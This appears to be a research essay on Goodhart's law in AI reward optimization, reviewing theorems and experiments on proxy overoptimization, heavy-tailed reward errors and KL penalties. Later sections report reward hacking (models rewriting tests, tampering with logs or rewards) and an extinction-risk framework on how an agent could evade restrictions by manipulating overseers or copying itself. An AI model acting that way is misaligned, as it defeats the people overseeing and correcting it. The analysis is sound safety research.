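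This seems to confuse the length of the records with the rarity of safe outcomes, which determines how many bits are needed to pick one out. If one record in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough, even if each record fills terabytes. For the bound to reach the suggested size, safe records would have to be extremely rare. They might be that rare among arbitrary strings of data, since nearly all of those are gibberish. But the second condition would then require safe records to be just as rare among the records an agent can actually bring about.

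### Why limited capability does better

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. It assumes that the agent is penalized for moving away from the policies that achieve V₀, using KL divergence as in the training of language models. Suppose those policies look equally good to anyone uninformed, but with some probability they differ in true value. Then however few bits about true utility the designer can supply, some proxy and penalty strength will give the agent an expected V above V₀.

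The proof gives the agent a proxy equal to a small multiple of true utility V plus independent, normally distributed noise. At first, weakening a very strong penalty raises expected V at a rate proportional to how much the true values of the starting policies vary. This is related to the earlier result that a little KL-penalized training raises V whenever U and V are positively correlated. The optimistic half of the paper therefore uses independent error, which critics of the independent-error theorems find unrealistic, but only to show that a helpful proxy exists.

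Goldilocks' law doesn't guarantee that a given proxy helps, that the gain is large, or that a developer could tell when to stop optimizing. Neither theorem specifies a level of capability at which the benefit turns into harm. The information bound applies to a perfect maximizer, so it supports only the weaker claim from *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* that some amount of optimization would be dangerous.

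### What carries the conclusion?

Much of the theorem's pessimistic conclusion comes from its assumption that V̄ is low. If maximizing an arbitrary reward were fairly harmless, V̄ would be close to V₀, leaving little room for a catastrophe in the paper's sense. The theorem extends the danger from arbitrary rewards to rewards that contain some, but not enough, information about what people want. This is useful because a common response to stories about paperclip maximizers is that nobody would choose such a silly goal. But the theorem doesn't show that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal would end badly. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that the claim that seeking power makes slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic had "yet to be rigorously established".

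The result also depends heavily on the condition that the proxy contains no extra information about the environment. In the case with the 9,000-bit minimum, suppose the environment is deterministic and one outcome in 1,000 is attainable, independently of whether it's safe. Then about one outcome in a billion is both safe and attainable. A designer who knew the environment could go down a list of all outcomes, find the first one that is both, and give it a reward of 1 and every other outcome a reward of 0. Specifying its place on the list takes about 31 bits. The perfect maximizer would then bring about a safe outcome every time, with a proxy that contains far less than 9,000 bits of information.

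No designer knows the environment that well, but designers do know something about it, and reward models learn from human judgements of real model outputs. It is unclear how much this reduces the information required, especially for situations unlike any that people have seen.

Another assumption is that the utilities of different outcomes are independent of each other, whereas the earlier theorems assumed independence between error and true utility. Under the new assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other outcome, however similar. In reality, a short rule against killing people conveys information about an enormous number of outcomes.

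Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true utility, and different groups are independent. The bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach a group, which they argue may be no higher than the probability that it can reach a single outcome. Their argument assumes that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them.

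Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and that each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, independently of the others. Then almost certainly every group has at least one attainable outcome, and the minimum falls from 9,000 bits to 9. Neither assumption is realistic, but the minimums they give differ by a factor of 1,000, so the conclusion depends heavily on how attainability varies among similar outcomes. Broad goals such as "people stay alive and in charge" can come true in many different ways, so the second assumption seems closer to the truth for them.

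### Does it apply to any objective in current use?

Marklund and colleagues state in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. They have good reason to want such a broad claim, because designers can patch individual failures but there may be too many to exclude in advance. A bound that covers every proxy with too little information would also apply to the patched rewards.

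But it's too strong as a claim about every objective. Nobody has measured how much information about true utility a reward model contains, how rare safe outcomes are, or how likely outcomes are to be attainable. Depending on the last two, the bound could be anything from a few bits to more than all the world's data. We can't infer the first from the size of the training set, since a terabyte of data might contain much less than a terabyte of information about what people want. And a reward model trained on real outputs probably violates the condition that it contain no extra information about the environment.

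The claim is also about objectives, while the argument for catastrophe is about systems. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often limit capability, the setting of Goldilocks' law, by penalizing departures from a base policy or stopping training early. Developers also often deploy systems with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective once it's in use, although it might behave as if it were, and they leave when frozen systems are safe to future work. Their theorem assumes a reward that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't cover designers who keep correcting the reward as they watch what the system does, which the paper lists among the most promising remedies.

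## What have trained systems shown about proxy error?

Plotting true utility against optimization requires people to judge a system's outputs at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined true utility V as its score. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, always labeling the higher-scoring one as better, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model's score was a proxy U.

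### The rise and fall of the gold score

They then optimized language models against the proxies, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N selection. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and count V from its baseline. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-N selection: V = d(α − βd)
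- reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000. They then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it held for results they hadn't seen when they chose it.

Under the best-of-N formula, V returns to the baseline when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The divergence is only about log N − 1, so if V peaked at N = 1,000, it would return to the baseline at an N of about 50 billion. Under the reinforcement learning formula, V returns to the baseline at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Training can reach that divergence much more easily, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Past the baseline, both formulas imply that V keeps falling without limit, which no experiment could confirm.

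Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may be sensitive to the training settings.

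*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are the gold measure. This is evidence for the broad claim that optimization exploits proxies, but it does not show how the errors are distributed.

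All these experiments are limited because a gold model is a stand-in for human judgement. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy can exploit that without lowering its gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that people's judgements can also differ from what they really want, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. But the gold model could also make the effect of optimization look worse than it is. A heavily optimized policy may write text unlike anything the gold model learned from, so some of the fall in the gold score may be the gold model's mistake.

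### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues wanted to know which of their theorems apply to real reward models. They had no measure of true utility, so they looked at the distribution of the scores U instead of the errors X. They tested two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Text it scored | Sample | Shape of the scores |
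|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens | Ambiguous |
| Starling 7B | Text written by Llama 7B-chat | 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens | Approximately normal |

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails in two ways. Probability plots compare the sorted scores with those that a normal or exponential distribution would produce. The Hill estimator uses only the largest scores to estimate how slowly a power-law tail would fall, and its estimate should stabilize if the tail is a power law. The estimate never stabilized on Llama's text. On random tokens, it stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a tail like x⁻⁵, and one outlier was also weak evidence of a heavy tail. They give more weight to the results on Llama's text because no sensible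 base policy writes random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about outputs that occur one time in a million, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text, repeatedly changing tokens to raise the score over 1,000 rounds. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. But Llama's log-probability of writing that sequence is about −1,340, or roughly once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

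A policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only 0.026 higher. Best-of-N selection with the same divergence would keep the best of about 1.7 million outputs, which would raise the average reward by about five standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed.

The sequence is an inefficient way to raise average reward because each extra point requires about 520 nats (1,340 divided by a gain of 2.57). With a heavy-tailed reward, the number of nats required per point would fall towards zero as the policy moved to more extreme outputs.

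The search is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The tail depends on the chance of getting any output that scores at least 2.24, which could be vastly higher than the chance of getting this particular one. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so some may have scores high enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

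In the later paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made rewards heavy-tailed by transforming the scores or adding random noise. They found that penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL divergence as a limiting case, kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. Their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, but that paper's measurements mostly suggested light tails. Because Zhang, Li and colleagues created the heavy tails themselves, their experiments don't show that ordinary reward models have them.

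### A prediction that failed

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Theorems 4 and 6 imply that if these errors were also independent of true utility, V, strong optimization should raise V without limit. But Gao and colleagues had already seen V fall.

Theorems 4 and 6 are about limits, so they allow a temporary fall in expected V, but common light-tailed errors don't. Suppose two outcomes have true utilities v and v + 1 and independent standard normal errors. The odds that an outcome with score u is the better one are proportional to exp(u − v − ½), which always increases with u. A higher score therefore means a higher expected V, and drawing more outcomes can't make the winner worse on average. The same is true of any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, including exponential and uniform errors.

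Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for normal V. Because the gold score fell, they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They thought the main cause was what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

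Kwa and colleagues likewise blame dependence between error and utility, suggesting that policies optimized for high error may produce features that are bad according to true utility. They say more research is needed to understand why. In a footnote, they offer two other explanations. Better search methods might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't.

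The last explanation is hard to dismiss. In Kwa and colleagues' simulations, independent heavy-tailed errors usually made V rise and then fall under best-of-N selection, so the shape of Gao and colleagues' curves doesn't show which explanation is right. The evidence about tails also comes from different reward models than the evidence about overoptimization. Separating the explanations would require measuring both on the same model.

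Another possible test is whether V falls below the baseline. Independent errors can't cause that under conditioning, best-of-N selection, or the optimal KL-penalized policy (when one exists), however heavy their tails are. Real reinforcement learning might lower V for other reasons, such as unstable training. But true reward ended below the baseline in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings when they trained without a penalty, which is hard to explain with independent errors.

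The theorems with independent errors have therefore been poor predictors. The reward models seemed to have the light tails that Theorems 4 and 6 require, but the theorems' optimistic conclusion didn't hold in practice. Theorem 5 and Corollary 1 describe failures that could look like overoptimization, but Kwa and colleagues found no reward model that clearly met their conditions. These results don't make the theorems false, but they do mean that a developer can learn little about whether a reward model is safe to optimize from its tails alone.

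Heavy tails might matter more for other kinds of reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded with its profits, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it would also leave the agent no incentive to avoid very large losses. In this example the true reward is heavy-tailed too, so Corollary 1 wouldn't apply.

Saying that a proxy's error depends on true utility explains little without specifying how, because some kinds of dependence are harmless. If a proxy gives every outcome twice its true utility V, the error equals V and is perfectly correlated with it, but the highest-scoring outcome is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. It also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in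 which an imperfect proxy can lead to steady improvement, a rise and fall, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. Dependence is compatible with all four patterns, so it doesn't predict which will occur.

### Overoptimization when rewards are bounded

The extreme tail of a learned reward model is always somewhat uncertain. Newer experiments avoid this by using rewards with a fixed maximum.

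Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted fraction that an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The stronger judge's scores served as the gold measure. Yang and colleagues didn't train on them because that judge cost 20 times as much.

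The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. The table gives the gold score in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and the dropout column shows the better of the two settings.

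| Model and subject | Peak, all criteria | Late, all criteria | Late, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The larger models scored higher throughout, but they didn't clearly lose less from their peaks. Dropout reduced the losses without preventing them.

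Heavy tails can't explain these results because the score is the fraction of criteria met, which can't be extreme. The results are evidence of dependence, which Yang and colleagues suggest arises because many criteria are generic. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer says. Late in training, the answers of the model trained on all the criteria became less varied and more like templates.

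The gold judge could be wrong here too. A constant bias would shift the whole curve without making it fall, but errors that grew as the answers changed could produce a false decline. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out from the two curves alone, so for evidence that the decline is real they rely on the template-like answers and the kinds of criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied.

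Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, didn't need a gold judge because their questions had known answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, each capped at three standard deviations from its usual level. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from a baseline of 50% to 7.2%. Because the reward was capped, heavy tails again can't explain the drop.

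Almost all of the fall came from missing answers. Before training, 90% of responses contained an answer in the required form, and afterwards 10.9% did. Responses couldn't exceed 256 tokens and the answer had to come last, but the reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer.

This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of trade-offs. Tokens are the limited resource, and the answer is the feature the proxy leaves out. The error depends on true utility here because the extra words that raise the score also leave no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and a test with a higher token limit would help settle this. They trained only one model with one random seed, and they designed the proxy to ignore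 correctness, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism without showing how common it is.

How bad the result looks also depends on how V is defined. Sahoo and Shenk track a second measure that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. From their figures, its average falls only from 0.10 to about 0.03. The training therefore did severe damage if a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, but little damage if a missing answer is merely useless.

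### Where accuracy matters, and how much data can help

If dependence is the problem, a reward model's average accuracy should poorly predict what happens when someone optimizes against it, and several results suggest that it does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that reward models are usually judged by how often they rank pairs of outputs correctly, which treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some errors are harmless or even useful in training. Across three families of language models, a measure that accounts for harmfulness usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward models need to be accurate among the best responses. Optimization concentrates on responses that score highly, so errors there have the most effect.

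More training data does help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded how high the gold score got before it stopped improving, using 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With M comparisons, the peak gain was close to

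a + b√(log M),

where a and b are fitted constants. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels always matched the gold model's preferences, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M did about as well.

Either way, more data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase. According to the square-root formula, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, a further 4,000-fold increase.

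Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. If σ is their standard deviation, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in V is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond a certain divergence, more optimization can't raise this ceiling without more data. They recommend increasing K in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

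They also checked the normality assumption on four prompts and found that the gold scores were skewed towards low values. The formula still fitted well, so a theorem's predictions can be accurate even when one of its assumptions is false. But the theory predicts only the height of the peak and doesn't explain the fall that follows. The proxy in their proof is the average gold reward given all the comparisons, so a policy that selects on it gets, on average, the gold reward that the proxy predicts. The results therefore bear on how much people can achieve with limited feedback, and hardly at all on the tails of the error or its dependence on V. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to locate each peak, which developers can't do with real human preferences.

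### When systems exploit the test itself

In all the experiments so far, the optimized model could influence its score only through the text it wrote. A model that can use tools has other ways to influence it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rewriting tests and tampering with logs or rewards among the ways models exploit their environment. Gao and colleagues didn't expect such behaviour in their experiments because their models weren't capable enough, but they warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy deliberately.

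These exploits support the broad claim that optimization exploits proxies. They aren't evidence about the tails of the error distribution, because a list of exploits doesn't describe that distribution. The harm from an exploit also depends on which systems the model can reach, which the independent-error theorems don't model.

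## What can an idealized theorem establish about a real system?

Developers add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its base policy, hoping this will limit how badly it can exploit a flawed reward. If a developer claims that the penalty is enough to make a flawed reward safe, a theorem could refute this as a general rule, show how the penalty might fail, identify what the developer should measure, or predict what will happen to a particular model. The realism required ranges from hardly any for a refutation to a great deal for a prediction. Some of the disagreement about the independence assumption comes from these different aims. The co-author who defended it wanted to show that optimization can fail even when nothing links error to true utility, while rotatingpaguro wanted advice that would apply to a real system.

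### Refuting a general rule

Even a very artificial counterexample refutes a rule if the rule covers it. If "safe" means that true utility V never falls below the baseline, the earlier example with three outputs is enough, and checking it takes only arithmetic. Its baseline is 0.74, and with a penalty weight β of 0.005, the optimal policy has an average V of 0.55.

The developer can't assume even that a strong enough penalty always makes a high-scoring policy an improvement. It does in the three-output example, where V rises to 0.86 when β is 0.05, but Corollary 1 shows that it can fail to when the proxy is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed. One of the earlier policies gained 15 points of proxy reward at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats, which is so small that V could hardly rise. Even if β were 1,000, the penalty would lower that policy's score by only 0.3 points. Kwa and colleagues add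 that the weakness is in KL divergence itself, so applying it to how often a policy visits each state doesn't help.

Kwa and colleagues also conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training current systems on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has. This doesn't follow, because KL penalties could fail under the conditions of Corollary 1 and still be the whole reason that training works under other conditions. Corollary 1 may not apply to the reward models they tested, which mostly looked light-tailed. They also point out that real errors probably depend on V, in which case a KL penalty may not be enough, but the three-output example shows that it can be.

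### From a policy that exists to one that training finds

Corollary 1 also shows how a KL penalty could fail, since a tiny divergence can allow a large change in average reward. It doesn't establish whether training would find such a policy. The policy in the example gets its gains from outputs with a reward above one million, which the base policy produces once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A developer who drew a billion outputs from the base policy would have a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing one.

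However, the policy changes during training. About 1 output in 1,000 has a reward above 10, so training will soon sample some of them. If all the high-scoring outputs use the same trick to different degrees, reinforcing those that score 10 makes those that score 100 more common, and so on up to a million. But if each is an unrelated fluke, reinforcing one doesn't make the others more common, and training probably never reaches the extreme ones.

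The distribution of rewards under the base policy is the same in both cases. Corollary 1 uses only the distributions of U and V, so the developer can't use it to determine which case applies. The answer depends on how outputs resemble each other and on how the network generalizes.

### What a limit leaves out

Theorem 5 does establish where selection leads, but only in the limit. Suppose V and the error X are independent and standard normal, except that with some small probability p, X is instead drawn from a power-law distribution and exceeds x with probability x⁻³. Theorem 5 applies however small p is, and expected V returns to its baseline of 0 in the limit.

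If 1 error in 1,000 is drawn from a power law, the average V falls from 2.6 among outcomes that score at least 5 to 0.3 among those that score at least 10. About 1 outcome in a million scores at least 10, so a developer could well run into this decline. If only 1 error in a trillion is drawn from a power law, outcomes that score at least 10 have an average V of 5.1, and the decline starts only at higher thresholds. Fewer than 1 outcome in a trillion scores even 10.

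The limit can even be the opposite of what happens in practice. If we replace the part of either error's tail beyond 10¹⁰⁰ with a normal tail, Theorem 6 applies instead of Theorem 5, and expected V goes to infinity. But no optimizer anyone could build would reach the scores where the original and modified versions differ.

Bounded rewards raise the same issue. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

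The table illustrates how large is large enough, using the earlier base policy, whose reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ and averages 1.5. Every reward above some cap is counted as equal to the cap. The table gives the divergence of a policy that gains 10 points of average reward by producing top-scoring outputs more often.

| Cap on the reward | Divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 nats |
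| 100 | 1.1 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats |

Theorem 1 is strictly false in every row, because no policy can average more than the cap. It's still a good guide to the last row, though a bad one to the first. Yang and colleagues' rubric scores, which couldn't exceed 100%, are much more like the first row.

### Choosing what to measure, and predicting

The theorems may be most useful for deciding what to measure. Theorems 1 and 2 imply that a small KL divergence is reassuring only if the proxy has a light tail. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is a reason to track chi-squared divergence instead, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a reason to ask which features the proxy leaves out and how low they could fall. None of this advice requires the models to be accurate in other respects.

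A theorem can also lead researchers to measure the wrong quantity, or only one of several that matter. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models because the outcome in their theorems depends on tails, but dependence between error and V was probably the bigger problem. Marklund and colleagues' bound is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how to measure the number of bits about true utility in a reward model.

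Prediction is the most demanding use of a theorem, and Theorems 4 and 6 predicted poorly. Aouad and colleagues' formula predicted well despite a false assumption, but only after they had fitted its constants to data. A developer can't use any of these theorems to determine whether a particular penalty is strong enough. They would have to train at several penalty strengths and measure true utility at each.

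### Models as credible worlds

Economists have long faced a version of this problem. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how a model with plainly false assumptions can explain anything. One of his two main examples is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market.

In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of each car and buyers don't. Quality varies evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since 3p/4 is less than p, nobody buys at any price. In reality, people buy used cars, but economists still regard Akerlof's paper as a major contribution.

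Sugden argues that the model describes an imaginary market that could exist, rather than a simplified version of a real one. Applying its conclusions to real markets takes an inductive inference, like inferring from housing segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia that Cleveland is probably segregated too. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is more credible, which requires assumptions that fit together and fit what people know about causes. He compares this to a realistic novel, whose events are invented but could have happened.

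People who defend the independence assumption usually say that it isolates a real mechanism. In the 2000 paper, Sugden raises a doubt about isolation using Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins on a checkerboard move until enough of their neighbours match them. He asks what you would have to seal off to turn a real city like Norwich into a checkerboard. *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, a later paper, treats isolation as a rival account of what models do.

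If you remove the rater's biases from a single human rating, the errors left are slips such as typing errors, which are plausibly independent of true utility. But when developers fit a reward model to many thousands of ratings, unrelated slips should mostly average out, while biases that the raters share don't. The independent errors that the theorem isolates are then the smaller part of the reward model's error.

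The Goodhart models vary a lot in how well they work as credible worlds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model works well in at least one case, because Sahoo and Shenk's legal model was almost an instance of it. The policy in the example for Corollary 1 makes some outputs ten trillion times as likely and otherwise barely changes, which is mathematically consistent but doesn't resemble anything training is known to produce.

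A credible story can still be false. Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, cite Grüne-Yanoff and Fumagalli as critics who think minimal models have limited epistemic value, and Sugden admits that he can't give anything close to a complete account of credibility. This matters more for advanced AI than for used cars. Economists have seen many markets, so their sense of what could happen in one is based on experience, but nobody has seen a system far more capable than people at everything. A story about such a system might seem credible mainly because it's vivid or familiar.

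### Do the Goodhart theorems share a mechanism?

A result might be more convincing if several models agree on it. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that biologists can't make a manageable model as general, realistic and precise as they would like, so they should try several models that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications.

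Levins also gave an example in which agreement between models is misleading. A standard equation for population growth implies that species that can multiply faster have smaller average populations, and a quite different predator–prey model implies the same. He traced both results to an unintended assumption that faster growth when numbers are low goes with a faster crash when they are high. Adding deaths from an outside predator to the first equation can reverse the result.

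*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out the method in more detail. A modeller finds a result that several models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, works out what that structure represents in the world, and then tests what would stop the structure from producing the result. The paper's main example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey averages rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the number of prey rises relative to the number of predators. This result still holds when the model includes a limit on the number of prey, or on how much each predator can catch.

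The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement isn't evidence of anything. Weisberg replied that robustness analysis only identifies the hypothesis, and that the evidence comes from the past success of that kind of mathematics in representing real populations. *Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova 2011) treats robustness analysis as a method of discovery rather than confirmation. *Robust!* (Houkes and Vaesen 2012) uses the same predator–prey equations to model how technologies spread, and argues from this example that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models. But Casini and Landes defend a role for it in confirmation.

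Even if Weisberg is right, the Goodhart theorems are weaker evidence about real systems than the pesticide result, because the mathematics of independent errors has no comparable record of success with reward models.

As a small robustness check, Kwa and colleagues include the conditioning theorems to show that the importance of heavy tails "is not just a quirk of KL divergence". This partly works, because in both Theorem 5 and Corollary 1 a heavy tail makes it possible to get extreme scores from error alone. But Corollary 1 only establishes that some bad policies exist, whereas Theorem 5 establishes where selection ends up if the error is independent.

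Once we add the three-output example and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's trade-offs, the results have much less in common. They all show that optimizing an imperfect proxy can fail. To see whether they also share a mechanism, we can make the same change to each model, as Weisberg does with the pesticide.

If we make the errors normal and keep them independent, the failure in Theorem 5 disappears, and V grows without limit if it has no upper bound. Lighter tails don't help in the other two models, which have no heavy tails to begin with. In those models, strong optimization can no longer push V below the baseline if we break the link between error and true utility. This change doesn't affect Theorem 5, which has no such link.

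Marklund and colleagues' information bound still holds under both changes. A proxy made of a little true utility V and a lot of independent normal noise has light tails, and its error is unrelated to V. If the proxy contains too few bits of information about V, a perfect maximizer could still do worse than uninformed behaviour in the kind of world they consider.

So at least three mechanisms share one name. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others, and the theorems don't corroborate each other in the way their shared conclusion suggests. But developers could fix one problem and still have the others.

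### What a model of extinction would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask which models could help evaluate the argument that AI would cause human extinction. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to extinction, but take no position on whether it's true.

They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has built one and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it's pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can help evaluate Bob's argument without being accurate, but it must include directions, travel times, and a Moon that moves. If the Moon stays still in the model, the model can't be used to judge his argument, however precise it is otherwise. A model that meets these conditions could still be inadequate,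 for example because it leaves out the Moon's diameter.

The argument for extinction that they examine runs as follows. People can't specify their values perfectly. A misspecified goal gives an agent reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, and enough of this would kill everyone. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent would fail. From this they derive conditions for an informative model:

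- The modellers chose it mainly for being a reasonably accurate picture of what they are studying. Chess is a good model of the game of chess but not of a medieval war.
- The things people care about aren't basic elements of the model. An agent with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" tells us nothing.
- The agent can modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
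- There is at least one way around restrictions. Other agents might respond to what the agent does, the agent might copy itself, the restrictions might be part of the environment, or the environment might work in ways its designer doesn't know about.

They illustrate the last condition with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody to act for it, build a second robot, erase the chalk, or find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer.

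A further condition is that a team of outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove them near-optimal. A model that fails only this condition could still be useful for experiments, but Kovarik and colleagues think it could not support rigorous theoretical arguments.

They don't apply these conditions to the Goodhart theorems one by one, but doing so is fairly easy. In the table, "allowed" means that the theorem covers environments with the feature, but its proof doesn't use the feature.

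| Theorem | Chosen to represent AI catastrophe | Values aren't basic elements | Agent can dismantle things | Extinction is an outcome | Way around restrictions | Experts could solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized training (Theorems 1 to 4) | No, language-model training | No | No | No | No | Yes, when an optimal policy exists |
| Conditioning (Theorems 5 and 6) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
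| Hackability (Skalse and colleagues) | No | No | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | In small environments |
| Trade-offs (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Doubtful | No | Partly, by using up omitted features | Partly, as a feature at its floor | No | Yes |
| Information bound (Marklund and colleagues) | Arguably | No | Allowed | Partly, as a very low V | Yes, the designer doesn't know the environment | Not in general |

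None of the theorems meets the condition about values, because V is just a number attached to each outcome. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out the reason people find their values hard to specify. We therefore can't use any of the theorems to evaluate the whole argument for extinction.

Simplified models can still inform parts of the case for catastrophe. A model in which the Moon stays still can show whether a rocket is pointing at the Moon, though not whether it will miss. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the risk into separate problems that simpler models could handle. Corollary 1 addresses one such problem by showing that a limit on KL divergence does not limit the average of a heavy-tailed proxy. The policies that exploit this don't need to persuade anyone, copy themselves or tamper with anything, because they satisfy the limit as written. Kovarik and colleagues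 call this kind of loophole "definition hacking" and leave it out of their list of ways around restrictions.

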